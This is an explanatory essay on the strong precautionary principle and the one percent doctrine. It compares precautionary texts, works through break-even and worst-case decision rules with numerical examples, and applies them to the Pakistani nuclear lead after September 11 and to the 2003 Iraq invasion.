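# The strong precautionary principle, the one percent doctrine and the case against acting on the worst case

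## What the precautionary principle says, in its weak and strong forms

In environmental and health policy, the precautionary principle is the idea that governments should guard against a serious harm before science has proved that it will occur. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), traces it to the *Vorsorgeprinzip* of German environmental policy in the mid-1970s and reports variations on it in at least fourteen international documents. Most people accept its weak forms, but the strong precautionary principle is far more contentious. It requires governments to restrict an activity that might cause serious harm, even on speculative evidence and at high cost, unless the activity's proponent shows that it is safe.

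The strong principle is one of several worst-case rules, which choose an action by the worst outcome it might avert and give probability little or no weight. Another is the one percent doctrine, which the journalist Ron Suskind attributed to US Vice President Dick Cheney. Under this doctrine, a government should respond to a catastrophic threat that has a one percent chance of being real as if it were certain. Critics call such rules incoherent, paralysing or easy to abuse, and defenders reply that governments which wait for proof often wait too long. People now have the same dispute over proposals to halt AI systems before anyone has proved them dangerous. Much of the disagreement is about wording, because people who argue about "the" precautionary principle often mean different rules.

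### Four parts, four texts

A precautionary rule must specify four things: which harms it covers, what evidence triggers action, what action follows, and who bears the burden of proof. The economist Alan Randall put the first three into a template, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reproduces. If the evidence of a threat exceeds level E and the threat is graver than level T, the rule requires a remedy stronger than level R. Each level can be set independently. Hardly anyone would object to a rule with a very low E and a very mild R, such as one that only requires a product label. The burden of proof matters most when evidence is thin, because whoever has to supply the missing evidence will lose.

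Four texts recur in the debate. The UN General Assembly adopted the World Charter for Nature in 1982. Governments agreed on the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), whose Principle 15 is the best-known formulation of the precautionary principle. The Wingspread Statement came from 32 scientists, lawyers, officials and activists who met in Wisconsin in January 1998. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting, published the statement as *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The fourth text is the final declaration of the first European Seas at Risk Conference, on marine protection, whose proceedings appeared in 1995.

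| Text | Harm | Evidence | Action | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Charter for Nature, paragraph 11(b) | Likely "significant risk to nature" | Possible adverse effects "not fully understood" | Examine exhaustively; do not proceed | On proponents, who must show that benefits outweigh potential damage |
| Rio Principle 15 | Serious or irreversible damage | Anything short of full scientific certainty | Cost-effective measures | Not mentioned |
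| Wingspread Statement | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | "Precautionary measures", unspecified | On the proponent |
| Seas at Risk declaration | A serious enough "worst case scenario" | "A small amount of doubt" about safety | Stop the activity | In effect on the proponent, who must remove the doubt |

The Rio Declaration is the natural baseline, and it demands less than people often suppose. Under Principle 15, a state may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" to put off cost-effective protection. It may still decline because the protection costs too much or because it lacks the means, since states are to apply the approach "according to their capabilities". The word "cost-effective" narrows the duty considerably. The Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 4* (1999), a collection of precautionary texts, includes a 1990 declaration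 from Bergen, Norway, that omits the word. It also includes the environmental article of the 1992 Treaty on European Union, which makes the precautionary principle a basis of Community policy but does not define it. The European Commission did not publish guidelines for applying the principle until 2000.

The Wingspread drafters dropped the limit to serious or irreversible damage, so that any threat of harm counts, and wrote that the proponent of an activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". Sunstein thinks the second change goes much further, though he adds that everything depends on what the proponent has to show. The statement sets no standard for this. In its introduction to the text, the Science and Environmental Health Network wrote that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness", which sounds close to a guarantee. The Internet Encyclopedia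 of Philosophy calls that reading a misconception and says that proponents have to show safety up to some threshold, where previously opponents had to show harm up to some threshold. On this milder reading, the shift also gives firms a reason to study their products, which they may prefer not to do if a product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise.

The World Charter is harder to classify as weak or strong, because commentators usually quote only the end of a sentence in paragraph 11, under which activities with poorly understood effects "should not proceed". Read alone, that clause would stop almost anything new. In context, it applies only to activities that are likely to pose a significant risk to nature. Activities that merely "may disturb nature" need an impact assessment and careful planning, and those likely to do irreversible damage are to be avoided. The sentence containing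 the "should not proceed" clause also requires proponents to demonstrate that expected benefits outweigh potential damage, which is a form of cost-benefit test. That test is hard to reconcile with the clause, because nobody fully understands the effects of a large new project in advance, and an official who applied the clause literally would seldom get as far as weighing the benefits.

The Seas at Risk formula is the clearest worst-case rule of the four texts. It changes both the trigger and the action. When an activity's worst case is grave enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about its safety justifies halting it. Severity replaces the evidence used in the other texts, so the worse the imaginable outcome, the less evidence is needed that it will happen.

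### From the truism to the prohibition

Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, counts at least twenty definitions of the precautionary principle, which are not compatible with one another, and arranges them on a continuum from weak to strong. The weak version is the Rio idea that lack of full certainty about a harm is not by itself a reason to put off affordable protection. Sunstein calls this a truism, since people buy smoke detectors and fasten seat belts without proof that they will need them. He still thinks it is worth stating, because nearly a fifth of Americans agreed in a 1998 poll that the country should take no costly steps against global warming "until we are sure" that it is really a problem, and industries facing regulation have an interest in encouraging that attitude.

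A finer division comes from Richard Stewart (2002), in *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty*. Stewart, also a legal scholar, distinguished four versions:

- **Nonpreclusion.** Scientific uncertainty does not bar regulators from acting on an activity that poses a risk of substantial harm.
- **Margin of safety.** Regulators hold an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted adverse effects.
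- **Best available technology.** Where an activity has an uncertain potential for substantial harm, regulators require the best available technology, unless its supporters show that it presents no appreciable risk.
- **Prohibitory.** Regulators ban such an activity, unless its supporters show that it presents no appreciable risk.

Suppose that a few animal studies link a new industrial solvent to cancer and others find nothing. Under the nonpreclusion version, the regulator may act but need not. The margin-of-safety version sets an exposure limit well below the lowest suspicious dose. The best-technology version requires every factory to fit the best filters on the market, and the prohibitory version bans the solvent until its maker shows that it is safe. The last two versions have the same trigger and burden of proof and differ only in the remedy, so "strong" can refer either to how little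 evidence triggers a rule or to how strict its remedy is. Stewart rejects both the technology requirement and the ban. He argues that uncertainty alone does not justify precaution, but that regulators should consider society's aversion to large harms and the value of learning more before a risky activity goes ahead.

Sunstein defines the version he critiques so that it lies near the prohibitory end. A "possible risk" to health, safety or the environment requires regulation, however speculative the evidence and however expensive the controls. To avoid absurdity, he adds that the risk must have some scientific plausibility, so one person's worry is not enough. That threshold is low, and for any risk that meets it there is "something like a presumption in favor of stringent regulatory controls".

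Some people do hold this view, so Sunstein was not attacking a straw man. Brent Blackwelder, then president of the environmental group Friends of the Earth, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2002 that the principle means preventing risky activities "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". The Seas at Risk declaration is at least as strict. Sunstein also claims that his definition fits many of the legal formulas "with relatively modest variations", which is more doubtful. He accepts that it does not fit Rio. It fits Wingspread only if "precautionary measures" means stringent measures, whatever they cost, and the signatories left that open. They also called for an examination of "the full range of alternatives, including no action", which is hard to reconcile with a presumption in favour of one answer.

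### Risk, uncertainty and the break-even probability

Decision theorists speak of "risk" only when someone can list the possible outcomes and give each a probability, as an insurer can with house fires. Under "uncertainty", the outcomes are known but their probabilities are not. Under "ignorance", even the list of outcomes is incomplete. In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) cites two examples of ignorance from the policy researchers Andrew Stirling and David Gee: the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer, and the link between "mad cow" disease in cattle and a fatal brain disease in humans. He notes that the precautionary principle is usually thought to apply only where precise predictions are impossible.

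Still, the case with known probabilities shows what a precaution has to achieve to be worth its price. Let a disaster have probability *p* and cause a loss *L*. A precaution costs *C* and removes a share *r* of the loss. Without the precaution the expected loss, meaning the loss multiplied by its probability, is *pL*. With it, the expected loss falls to *p*(1 − *r*)*L*, but the cost *C* is now certain. The precaution pays when

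*C* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to *p* > *C* / (*rL*).

The break-even probability is the cost of a precaution divided by the loss it would prevent if the disaster happened. If a town can build a flood wall for 2 million dollars, and the wall would prevent 80 percent of the 500 million dollars of damage a flood would do, the break-even probability is 2 / (0.8 × 500), or 0.5 percent over the life of the wall. The town only has to judge whether the probability of a flood is above or below that figure, which is much easier than estimating the probability itself. For this reason, analysts of counterterrorism spending use the same calculation for attacks whose likelihood nobody can state.

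The formula also shows why critics cannot dismiss precaution just by pointing out that most feared disasters never come. A false alarm is action against a threat that was not real, and a miss is a failure to act on a real one. If two hundred towns each build the wall and one flood comes, 199 of the walls were false alarms, but the towns still break even because they spent 400 million dollars and saved 400 million. Scientists ordinarily guard more against false alarms than misses, because a false finding, once accepted, misleads later work. But a regulator who wrongly declares a chemical safe may do much more damage than one who wrongly restricts it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many defenders of precaution would therefore have regulators tolerate more false alarms to reduce misses. How many more they should tolerate depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

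A larger loss justifies the wall at a lower probability. If the flood would do 50 billion dollars of damage, the same wall pays at a probability of 0.005 percent. If the loss has no upper limit, any probability above zero is enough, and the calculation becomes a worst-case rule. This is the most respectable argument for the strong principle, but its weak point is the cost *C*, which so far has included only the price of concrete. Precautions can also create or increase other dangers, known as countervailing risks. When the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to ban most asbestos products in 1989, a court pointed out that many of the likely substitutes were known to cause cancer. Similarly, if the flood wall pushes water onto a village downstream, at an expected loss of 2 million dollars, the full cost rises to 4 million. For the original, smaller flood loss, the break-even probability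 then doubles to 1 percent. If the precaution carries a small chance of a catastrophe of its own, there may be an enormous potential loss on each side of the comparison, and the size of the original threat no longer settles whether to act. Sunstein bases his main objection, that the strong principle forbids every option including inaction, on cases like these.

It can be sensible to accept a higher expected loss to avoid a small chance of a large one. Sunstein gives the example of a choice between a certain loss of 20 dollars and a one percent chance of losing 1,980 dollars. The gamble has the lower expected loss, 19.80 dollars, yet most people would rather pay the 20. People who insure their houses reason in the same way. A town that did so might build its wall at a probability somewhat below 0.5 percent, but it would still require some minimum probability before building.

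Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, ignores probability. A town that followed it would build a flood wall if the most it could lose was 102 million dollars with the wall and 500 million without it, even if the chance of a flood were one in a billion. A de minimis threshold, a probability below which a risk may be ignored, blocks results like this. Boyer-Kassem reports that regulatory agencies use such thresholds and that most writers on precaution accept them, because without one the precautionary principle could apply to any far-fetched outcome. But applying a threshold requires at least a rough idea of the probability, which nobody has under real uncertainty.

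### A rule for choosing, for procedure or for belief

The principle, as described so far, is a rule for choosing actions based on the possible harm and the evidence for it. Philosophers have proposed two other readings.

On the procedural reading, the principle governs how people reach a decision but doesn't dictate what they decide. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration can be read this way. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the view, it rules out only the argument that a lack of full certainty is by itself a reason for inaction. A reversed burden of proof is also procedural. But a procedural rule can sometimes determine the choice. The philosopher Martin Peterson once formulated a rule that removes any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome below some fixed level. Formally, the rule only narrows the list of options, but if every option except one carries some remote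 chance of disaster, only that one remains.

The principle can be read as a rule for forming beliefs from evidence. The German philosopher Hans Jonas recommended a "heuristic of fear", which gives pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones. Critics object that anyone who discounts evidence in one direction will end up with distorted beliefs. One answer is to separate what regulators assume from what scientists believe. To set a limit for humans, toxicologists usually divide a dose that seems acceptable in animals by 100. They adopt this factor as a cautious default, without having to believe that humans are 100 times more sensitive than rats, and can replace it when they have better data.

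The dispute over whether the principle is coherent is mainly about its use as a rule for choosing actions. Boyer-Kassem notes that Peterson, who argues that the principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice, still allows it a role in guiding beliefs or constraining procedure. A principle that only rules out one bad argument for delay cannot forbid every course of action, because it does not determine which action to take. For the same reason, it gives little help to an official who has heard all the admissible arguments about a doubtful chemical and must decide whether to let the factory open.

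## The one percent doctrine: what was said and what rule it states

The one percent doctrine, at least as people usually quote it, gives an official a rule to follow. It comes from a White House briefing in late November 2001, about ten weeks after the September 11 attacks. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, describes the background in his memoir, *At the Center of the Storm* (2007). A Western intelligence service had told the CIA that two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Chaudhry Abdul Majeed, had met Osama bin Laden and his deputy Ayman al-Zawahiri in Afghanistan that August. They had discussed around a campfire how al-Qaeda should build a nuclear device. Mahmood had been director for nuclear power at Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission and now chaired the charity Ummah Tameer-e-Nau (UTN). The head of Libyan intelligence told a CIA officer that UTN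 had tried to sell Libya a nuclear weapon.

### Two accounts of one remark

Suskind published the first account of the briefing in his book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006). According to *Time* magazine's introduction to Suskind's excerpt, *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway*, Tenet was briefing Vice President Cheney and the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice. Cheney said the country had to find a new way to deal with a "low-probability, high-impact event", and then proposed one. Suskind read the passage aloud in a PBS NewsHour interview, also titled *The One Percent Doctrine*. If there was a one percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build or develop a nuclear weapon, Cheney said, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response". He added: "It's not about our analysis or finding a preponderance of evidence."

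Tenet remembers it a little differently. In his version, President Bush was also in the room, and Cheney asked whether al-Qaeda already had a nuclear weapon. A CIA analyst replied that a traditional assessment would say it probably did not, "but I can't assure you they don't". Cheney then said that if there was a one percent chance that they did, "you have to pursue it as if it were true". Tenet's account doesn't include the line about analysis and evidence, which is the basis for much of the criticism.

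The substance of the quotation is fairly well attested, but the exact wording is not. Both accounts include the one percent figure, the nuclear threat and the idea of acting as if the threat were real. They may not be independent, because Tenet wrote after Suskind's book had come out, and a reviewer in Commonweal observed that the book shows events through Tenet's eyes. In Democracy Now!'s *The One Percent Doctrine*, Suskind said that he had more than a hundred sources, whom he would not identify, and that people should not assume Tenet was a primary one. The Week's *The One Percent Doctrine* quotes a review by the journalist Barton Gellman, who thought that the point of view of retired intelligence professionals dominated the book. Those professionals had reason to resent a rule that made their analysis matter less, and Tenet had an interest in defending decisions he had helped to make.

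Cheney's interviews from that year are better evidence of his reasoning than of the quotation. The doctrine did not come up in the White House's *Interview of the Vice President by John King, CNN* (2006), recorded in June, the month the book appeared. In September he explained his thinking on *Meet the Press*, reproduced in the American Presidency Project's *Interview of the Vice President by Tim Russert, NBC News* (2006). He said the real threat was an al-Qaeda cell in an American city with a nuclear weapon or a biological agent. He also said that if the September 11 attackers had had a nuclear bomb, the death toll would have rivalled that of all the wars America had ever fought. He saw it as part of his job "to think about the unthinkable". He argued from the size of the loss and gave no probability.

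### What became of the Pakistani lead

Pakistan had already detained Mahmood and Majeed on 23 October 2001 at American request, as Albright and Higgins (2002) report in *Pakistani Nuclear Scientists*. But according to Tenet, the interrogators treated UTN's officials with deference and let them go home each day. After the briefing, Bush sent Tenet to Islamabad to press President Pervez Musharraf. Musharraf objected that these were men hiding in caves and that his experts thought a bomb was well beyond their reach. Tenet asked him to investigate UTN more vigorously and inventory Pakistan's nuclear material, and Musharraf agreed to help.

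American experts then ran polygraph tests. Mahmood failed tests about the meetings, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy. Tenet writes that Mahmood eventually confirmed the August meeting and admitted sharing a rough, hand-drawn bomb design. When Mahmood told bin Laden that the hardest part was getting the fissile material, bin Laden asked, "What if we already have the material?" Mahmood said he did not know whether the question was hypothetical.

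The UN Security Council froze UTN's assets that December, according to Fox News' *Pakistani Nuke Scientist Met With Bin Laden, Son Says*, and the Mapping Militants Project's *Ummah Tamir-e-Nau* dates the group's end to 2002. Tenet concluded that the CIA and its partners had apparently disrupted UTN early in its dealings with al-Qaeda. Soon after the arrests, however, Katie Mantell of SciDev.Net reported that Pakistan had charged neither man and saw no indication that they had handed over nuclear information or materials. Mahmood's son told the Associated Press that bin Laden had asked for help with a bomb and that his father had refused (*Bin Laden sought Pakistani's help to make nuclear weapons*, Lawrence Journal-World). Mahmood later told the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that he had only wanted money for a technical college in Kabul.

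Whether this was a false alarm therefore depends on whether the version of Cheney's sentence one uses refers to Pakistani scientists helping al-Qaeda towards a bomb or to al-Qaeda already having a weapon. Mahmood's confession suggests that the first threat was at least partly real, but the second apparently was not, and the analyst's "probably not" was right about it.

### Investigate, prepare or attack

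Treating a threat as certain "in terms of our response" could mean three different things. A government could investigate as if the threat were true, which is what Tenet did in Pakistan. It could prepare as if the threat were true. Around the same time, the US Department of Energy sent radiation detectors to New York because of unsubstantiated rumours that someone had smuggled in a small nuclear device, and officials tried to keep the president and vice president in separate places. Or a government could attack as if the threat were true, by bombing the suspects or invading the country that harboured them.

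Of these, only an attack is drastic. The burden of investigation and preparation is usually small compared with the damage from a nuclear explosion, and a government can stop both if the lead yields nothing. Few people, if any, think Tenet should not have made his trip. An attack, however, kills people even if the threat was not real, and later evidence can't undo it.

Suskind interprets the doctrine in the broadest sense. He told The American Prospect that it made "mere suspicion" the standard for using American power, and he told Democracy Now! that it shaped events from Afghanistan to Iraq. Tenet thinks this is a misinterpretation. He is convinced that Cheney did not mean that officials should ignore contrary evidence or apply the rule to every threat to national security. In Tenet's view, weapons of mass destruction in terrorist hands were a special case because one such attack "would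 change history". The word "pursue" and the government's response to UTN both fit his reading, but neither shows how officials reasoned about other threats. Tenet's own version is also stricter than Cheney's remark in one respect. He writes that "we must rule out any possibility" of terrorists succeeding, which sets the threshold at zero. No investigation can rule out every possibility, and Tenet admits that he still doesn't know how many other groups like UTN exist.

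Another common mistake is to read the doctrine as a rule about belief. In *Cheney ... The Fatal Touch*, the essayist Joan Didion summarised it as the rule that a suspicion with a one percent chance of truth "must be considered true". The review published in the South China Morning Post as *The One Percent Doctrine* quoted Cheney without the words "in terms of our response", which invites the same mistake. In both Suskind's version and Tenet's, the rule is about what to do, so an official can follow it while believing that the threat is 99 percent likely to be imaginary.

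### The rule, stated exactly

Let *p* be the probability that a catastrophic threat is real. The one percent doctrine then has two parts:

- If *p* is 1 percent or more, choose the response that would be right if *p* were 100 percent.
- If *p* is below 1 percent, the doctrine requires nothing, and officials fall back on their ordinary judgement.

The second part is an inference, since Cheney said only what to do if there was a one percent chance. He may well have meant "one percent" as a figure of speech for any small chance. If so, the rule has no threshold and would require a response to almost any story about a bomb.

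Under the literal rule, the response changes abruptly at 1 percent and stays the same above it, so officials respond to a 2 percent threat exactly as they would to a 90 percent one. The rule also requires analysis, despite what Cheney said, because somebody has to judge whether the chance is one percent or one in ten thousand. The CIA analyst at the briefing offered no number, and probably nobody could have given one reliable enough to tell 1 percent from 0.5 percent. Charles Petzold (2006) objects in *Summer Reading*, a blog post on Suskind's book, that one percent is a very easy standard to meet, since almost any hunch might have that much chance of being right. Many hunches are much less likely than that, but others can seldom show that an official who wants to act has overestimated the chance.

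If a threat is certain, a response is worth its cost when it costs less than the loss it prevents. The doctrine treats a 1 percent threat as certain, so it allows officials to spend up to the full loss, a hundred times what the break-even formula would allow.

### A worked example

Suppose an attack would kill 100,000 people, and a military response would certainly prevent it but would kill 5,000. If the attack is certain, the response saves 95,000 lives on balance and is clearly right. If the attack has a 1 percent chance of being real, the expected loss from doing nothing is 1,000 lives, a fifth of the number the response would kill. The break-even probability is 5 percent (5,000 / 100,000), but the doctrine requires the response at 1 percent. If new evidence lowers the estimate to 0.9 percent, the expected loss falls only from 1,000 lives to 900, but the doctrine no longer requires any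 response.

Other rules for dealing with dangerous possibilities give different answers to the same case.

| Rule | Threat at 0.9 percent | Threat at 1 percent | Threat at 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least expected loss | Do not respond | Do not respond | Respond |
| Insurance | Respond only if willing to pay over five times the expected loss | Respond only if willing to pay five times the expected loss | Respond |
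| Maximin | Respond | Respond | Respond |
| Strong precautionary principle | Restrict if the threat is plausible | Restrict if the threat is plausible | Restrict if the threat is plausible |
| One percent doctrine | Nothing required | Respond | Respond |

Insurance premiums depend on probability, which weakens the common defense of the doctrine as a kind of insurance. If a house worth 300,000 dollars has a 1 percent chance of burning down this year, the expected loss is 3,000 dollars. A cautious owner might pay 4,000 or 5,000 dollars for cover. An owner who treated the fire as certain would pay almost 300,000.

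Maximin would favour the response however small the chance of an attack, because it ignores probability and 5,000 deaths are fewer than 100,000. The doctrine does let officials ignore threats that are unlikely enough.

The strong precautionary principle sets no number, but it assigns the burden of proof. Cheney's one percent doctrine doesn't assign one explicitly, but it creates one in practice, since a suspect has to get the probability of guilt below 1 percent to escape the response. An environmental regulator who follows the strong principle usually stops someone else from doing something new, whereas a government that follows the doctrine may have to do something new and dangerous itself. Critics can then ask whether the government's response has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

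### One hundred suspects

The doctrine works worst when there are many threats, as there were after September 11. Besides UTN and the rumoured device in New York, Tenet describes a captured al-Qaeda trainer's claim, later recanted, that Russian criminals were to bring nuclear material into the city. In late 2002 and early 2003 there was a stream of reports that al-Qaeda's leaders in Saudi Arabia were negotiating to buy three Russian nuclear devices. The CIA never established what became of those devices.

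Suppose intelligence officers have 100 suspect groups and know that exactly one is preparing the attack that would kill 100,000 people, but have no idea which. Each group has a 1 percent chance of being the one, so the doctrine requires a full response to all of them. If each response took 5,000 lives, the government would sacrifice 500,000 lives to prevent 100,000 deaths, and 99 of the 100 responses would be to false alarms.

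Dropping the assumption that exactly one group is guilty doesn't help much. If each group had an independent 1 percent chance of being guilty, there would be one real plot on average and a 37 percent chance of none. The responses would still cause 500,000 deaths to prevent an expected 100,000.

Suppose the officers find another 100 groups that look just as suspicious, while still knowing that exactly one is guilty. Each group's probability drops to 0.5 percent, so the doctrine no longer requires action against any of them, although an attack is as certain as before. A defender could reply that officials should apply the rule to the groups as a whole, but then they should have done the same with the first 100. The rule would then not have required attacking all 100, because that does more harm than it prevents even when one group is certainly guilty. The doctrine's requirements therefore depend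 on whether officials treat the groups as one large threat or many small ones, and Cheney did not say in his remark which they should do.

The investigative reading gives much better results in this example. Suppose a thorough inquiry into one group does harm equivalent to 100 deaths and reliably shows whether the group is guilty. Investigating all 100 groups then does harm equivalent to 10,000 deaths, and a military response to the guilty one adds another 5,000. The total is 15,000, compared with 100,000 if the government does nothing and 500,000 if it attacks every group. Real inquiries are sometimes wrong and may take too long, but even with a 10 percent chance of missing the guilty group, the expected total would be only 24,500. Investigating a one percent threat as if it were real can be an excellent policy because it lets a government avoid acting on the 99 percent of such threats that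 are not real.

### When one percent is enough

The best defence of the doctrine is that the example makes the attack too small. Petzold rejects the doctrine but grants that it sounds reasonable at first, since a response to a possible disaster must take account of how bad the disaster would be. Cheney himself compared the deaths from an attack with those in all of America's wars, which total more than a million. If an attack would kill a million people and has a 1 percent chance of happening, the expected loss is 10,000 lives. A response that kills 5,000 people is then justified at 1 percent, just as it would be if the attack were certain.

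If the only choice is between one response and doing nothing, this defence holds whenever the response would prevent a loss at least 100 times as large as the loss it causes. If a response would kill 5,000 people, the loss it would prevent has to be at least 500,000 lives. Tenet's trip to Pakistan easily passed this test. An invasion might not, since a war can kill a great many people and its losses are hard to predict.

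However, an argument from the size of the loss doesn't support a threshold of 1 percent in particular. With a million lives at stake, the break-even probability for the same response is 0.5 percent, so a government should also act at 0.9 percent, where the doctrine requires nothing. Petzold raises a related objection, asking why the administration did not treat devastating climate change as a certainty in its response if a one percent chance of catastrophe is enough. Tenet could answer that Cheney meant the rule only for weapons of mass destruction. But if the reason for the rule is the enormous loss, it is hard to see why it should apply to only one kind of enormous loss.

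The defence also becomes weaker when a less harmful response is available. Suppose a threat puts a million people at risk. Arrests and interrogations would do harm equivalent to 10 deaths and remove 90 percent of the danger, while a military attack would kill 5,000 people and remove all of it. If the threat is certain, the arrests still leave 100,000 expected deaths, so the attack is better. If the threat has a 1 percent chance of being real, the arrests leave only 1,000 expected deaths, and preventing those by attacking instead would cause 4,990 more deaths. The attack still passes the break-even test against doing nothing, but it is worse than the arrests. At 1 percent, the attack would be the better choice only if the bomb threatened about five million people and the attack killed no more people than its planners expected.

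## The Iraq war as a case of precautionary action

On 19 March 2003 the United States, Britain and several allies invaded Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have. Suskind presents the war as a result of the one percent doctrine. In *Precaution Against Terrorism* (2006), Jessica Stern, who studies terrorism, and Jonathan Wiener, a law professor who works on risk regulation, compare the war with environmental precaution. They argue that the Bush administration adopted the precautionary principle against terrorism while rejecting it for food and the climate.

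### From a strategy to an invasion

The administration set out its reasoning in *The National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2002), published that September. During the Cold War, the United States had relied on the threat of retaliation to deter Soviet leaders, who did not want to be destroyed. Terrorists who seek martyrdom and have no territory are harder to deter, and the administration feared that "rogue states" would arm them. It concluded that America had to act against such threats before they were "fully formed". The greater the threat, it wrote, "the greater is the risk of inaction", and the stronger the case for acting despite uncertainty about when and where the enemy would strike.

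The strategy's reasoning resembles the Seas at Risk formula, in which the severity of a possible harm makes up for missing evidence. But the strategy accepted uncertainty only about the time and place of an attack, not about whether the enemy had any weapons. The administration also promised to weigh the consequences of its actions and warned other nations not to use pre-emption as a pretext for aggression. A government could therefore follow the whole strategy and still decline most wars.

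Bush went further in his *Address to the Nation on Iraq From Cincinnati, Ohio* (2002), delivered on 7 October, days before Congress voted on the use of force. He stated as fact that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. He said of Saddam Hussein's progress towards a nuclear weapon that "we don't know exactly, and that's the problem". Before the 1991 Gulf War, the best intelligence had put an Iraqi bomb eight to ten years away, but inspectors later learned that Iraq would probably have had one by 1993. Bush therefore treated ignorance as a reason to act. He said Americans could not wait for final proof that might be "a mushroom cloud", and had "every reason to assume the worst".

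He considered waiting, but called it "the riskiest of all options" because Saddam would only grow stronger. To people who worried that removing Saddam would destabilise Iraq, he replied that the situation "could hardly get worse", which put the countervailing risks of the war at close to zero.

British prime minister Tony Blair gave the fullest precautionary argument for the war a year after the invasion, when searchers had still found no weapons of mass destruction. In his Sedgefield speech, *This may be the law, but should it be* (2004), Blair denied that he had ever called Iraq an imminent threat to Britain. He said September 11 had altered "the balance of risk", though it had not created the danger from Saddam. He conceded that Saddam might never have used such weapons and that terrorists might never have obtained them. "But do we want to take the risk?" he asked, and answered that he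 did not.

Blair compared the decision to go to war with an intelligence warning of an attack on Heathrow airport. The government had sent more police and still did not know whether the warning was true. He asked whether people would prefer ministers to act and be wrong, or to do nothing and hope. Most people would choose the extra police, but guarding an airport costs little, and we can infer little from it about whether to invade a country. The political theorist David Runciman (2004) noted in *The Precautionary Principle* that Blair also called this "not a time to err on the side of caution", meaning caution about going to war. Runciman replied that an argument that can be used for both caution and its opposite can justify anything.

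### Iraq had to prove a negative

For most of the 1990s, the United States and the UN Security Council had to find evidence of Iraqi weapons before they could justify further sanctions or force. UN inspectors searched for it until 1998. In late 2002 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final chance to declare and dismantle its programmes. That December the White House press secretary, Ari Fleischer, said the burden of proof lay with Saddam. Secretary of State Colin Powell made the same point central to his speech to the Security Council on 5 February 2003. Canada's foreign minister said the speech transferred the burden from the United States to Saddam. Madeleine Albright, President Clinton's secretary of state, also thought the burden was Iraq's. On 18 March, in his *2003 Statement on Iraq*, Blair put a motion to the House of Commons that took the weapons for granted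 and accused Iraq of failing to cooperate "actively, unconditionally and immediately" with the inspectors.

There was a case for putting the burden of proof on Iraq. Saddam had used chemical weapons against Iran and against Iraqis, had deceived inspectors before, and was better placed than anyone to find out what weapons remained. Environmentalists similarly argue that a chemical company should have to show that its product is safe because the company has the relevant information.

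A burden of proof is useful only if some evidence could meet it. Stern and Wiener point out that if Saddam had disclosed some weapons, he would have increased suspicion that he was hiding more, and if he had said he had none, officials would have called it stonewalling. Inspectors returned in late 2002 and found no weapons, but American intelligence agencies were unpersuaded. A search can be evidence for weapons only if a different result would have been evidence against them, so if a discovery would have made officials more suspicious, finding nothing should have made them at least a little less suspicious.

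Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, complained afterwards that they had never said Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, only that it could not answer all their questions. For the Bush administration, he said, "unaccounted for" meant "existing". For example, Iraq had admitted to producing more than 30,000 litres of anthrax and other biological agents, and inspectors thought the true amount was probably two to four times as large. In his Cincinnati speech, Bush called this a "massive stockpile" capable of killing millions. The inspectors had estimated how much Iraq once produced, but that did not show how much it still had.

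Iraq's leaders made their position worse. They had secretly destroyed the weapons in the summer of 1991, according to a Belfer Center summary of research by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer. Yet Iraqi officials continued to behave as if they had something to hide, even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) explains that both further revelations and continued denial made it unlikely that other countries would lift sanctions. Saddam's regime also avoided keeping written records, PBS (2004) reported, so it had few documents to prove what it had destroyed. Saddam was slow to see how much September 11 had changed American policy, and by the time he readmitted the inspectors it was "far too late", according to The Independent.

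Saddam therefore bears some of the blame for the world's mistaken belief. But nobody had told him what proof would be enough, and the penalty for failing to provide it was invasion. The Wingspread Statement also does not specify a standard of proof.

### Pre-emptive and preventive war

A pre-emptive war is a strike against an enemy that is about to attack. McLean, Patterson and Williams, in *Risk assessment, policy-making and the limits of knowledge*, cite Israel in 1967, which struck first after its intelligence services detected a threat from its neighbours. A preventive war targets a threat that is not imminent, usually because a government expects a later war to be worse. The Bush administration spoke of acting "preemptively", but the invasion of Iraq was preventive. Blair had told Parliament in September 2002 that he could not say Saddam would use his weapons that year or even the next.

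The classic legal test comes from a dispute over a British raid in 1837, when British forces crossed into American territory and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that self-defence could excuse such a raid only if the need was "instant, overwhelming and leaving no choice of means and no moment for deliberation". The attackers also had to use no more force than necessary. The eighteenth-century jurist Emmerich de Vattel had already warned that a nation acting on "vague and doubtful suspicions" might itself become the aggressor.

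The wording of the UN Charter is stricter. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about whether that permits a strike even against an imminent attack. To use force against other threats, governments need the Security Council's authorization.

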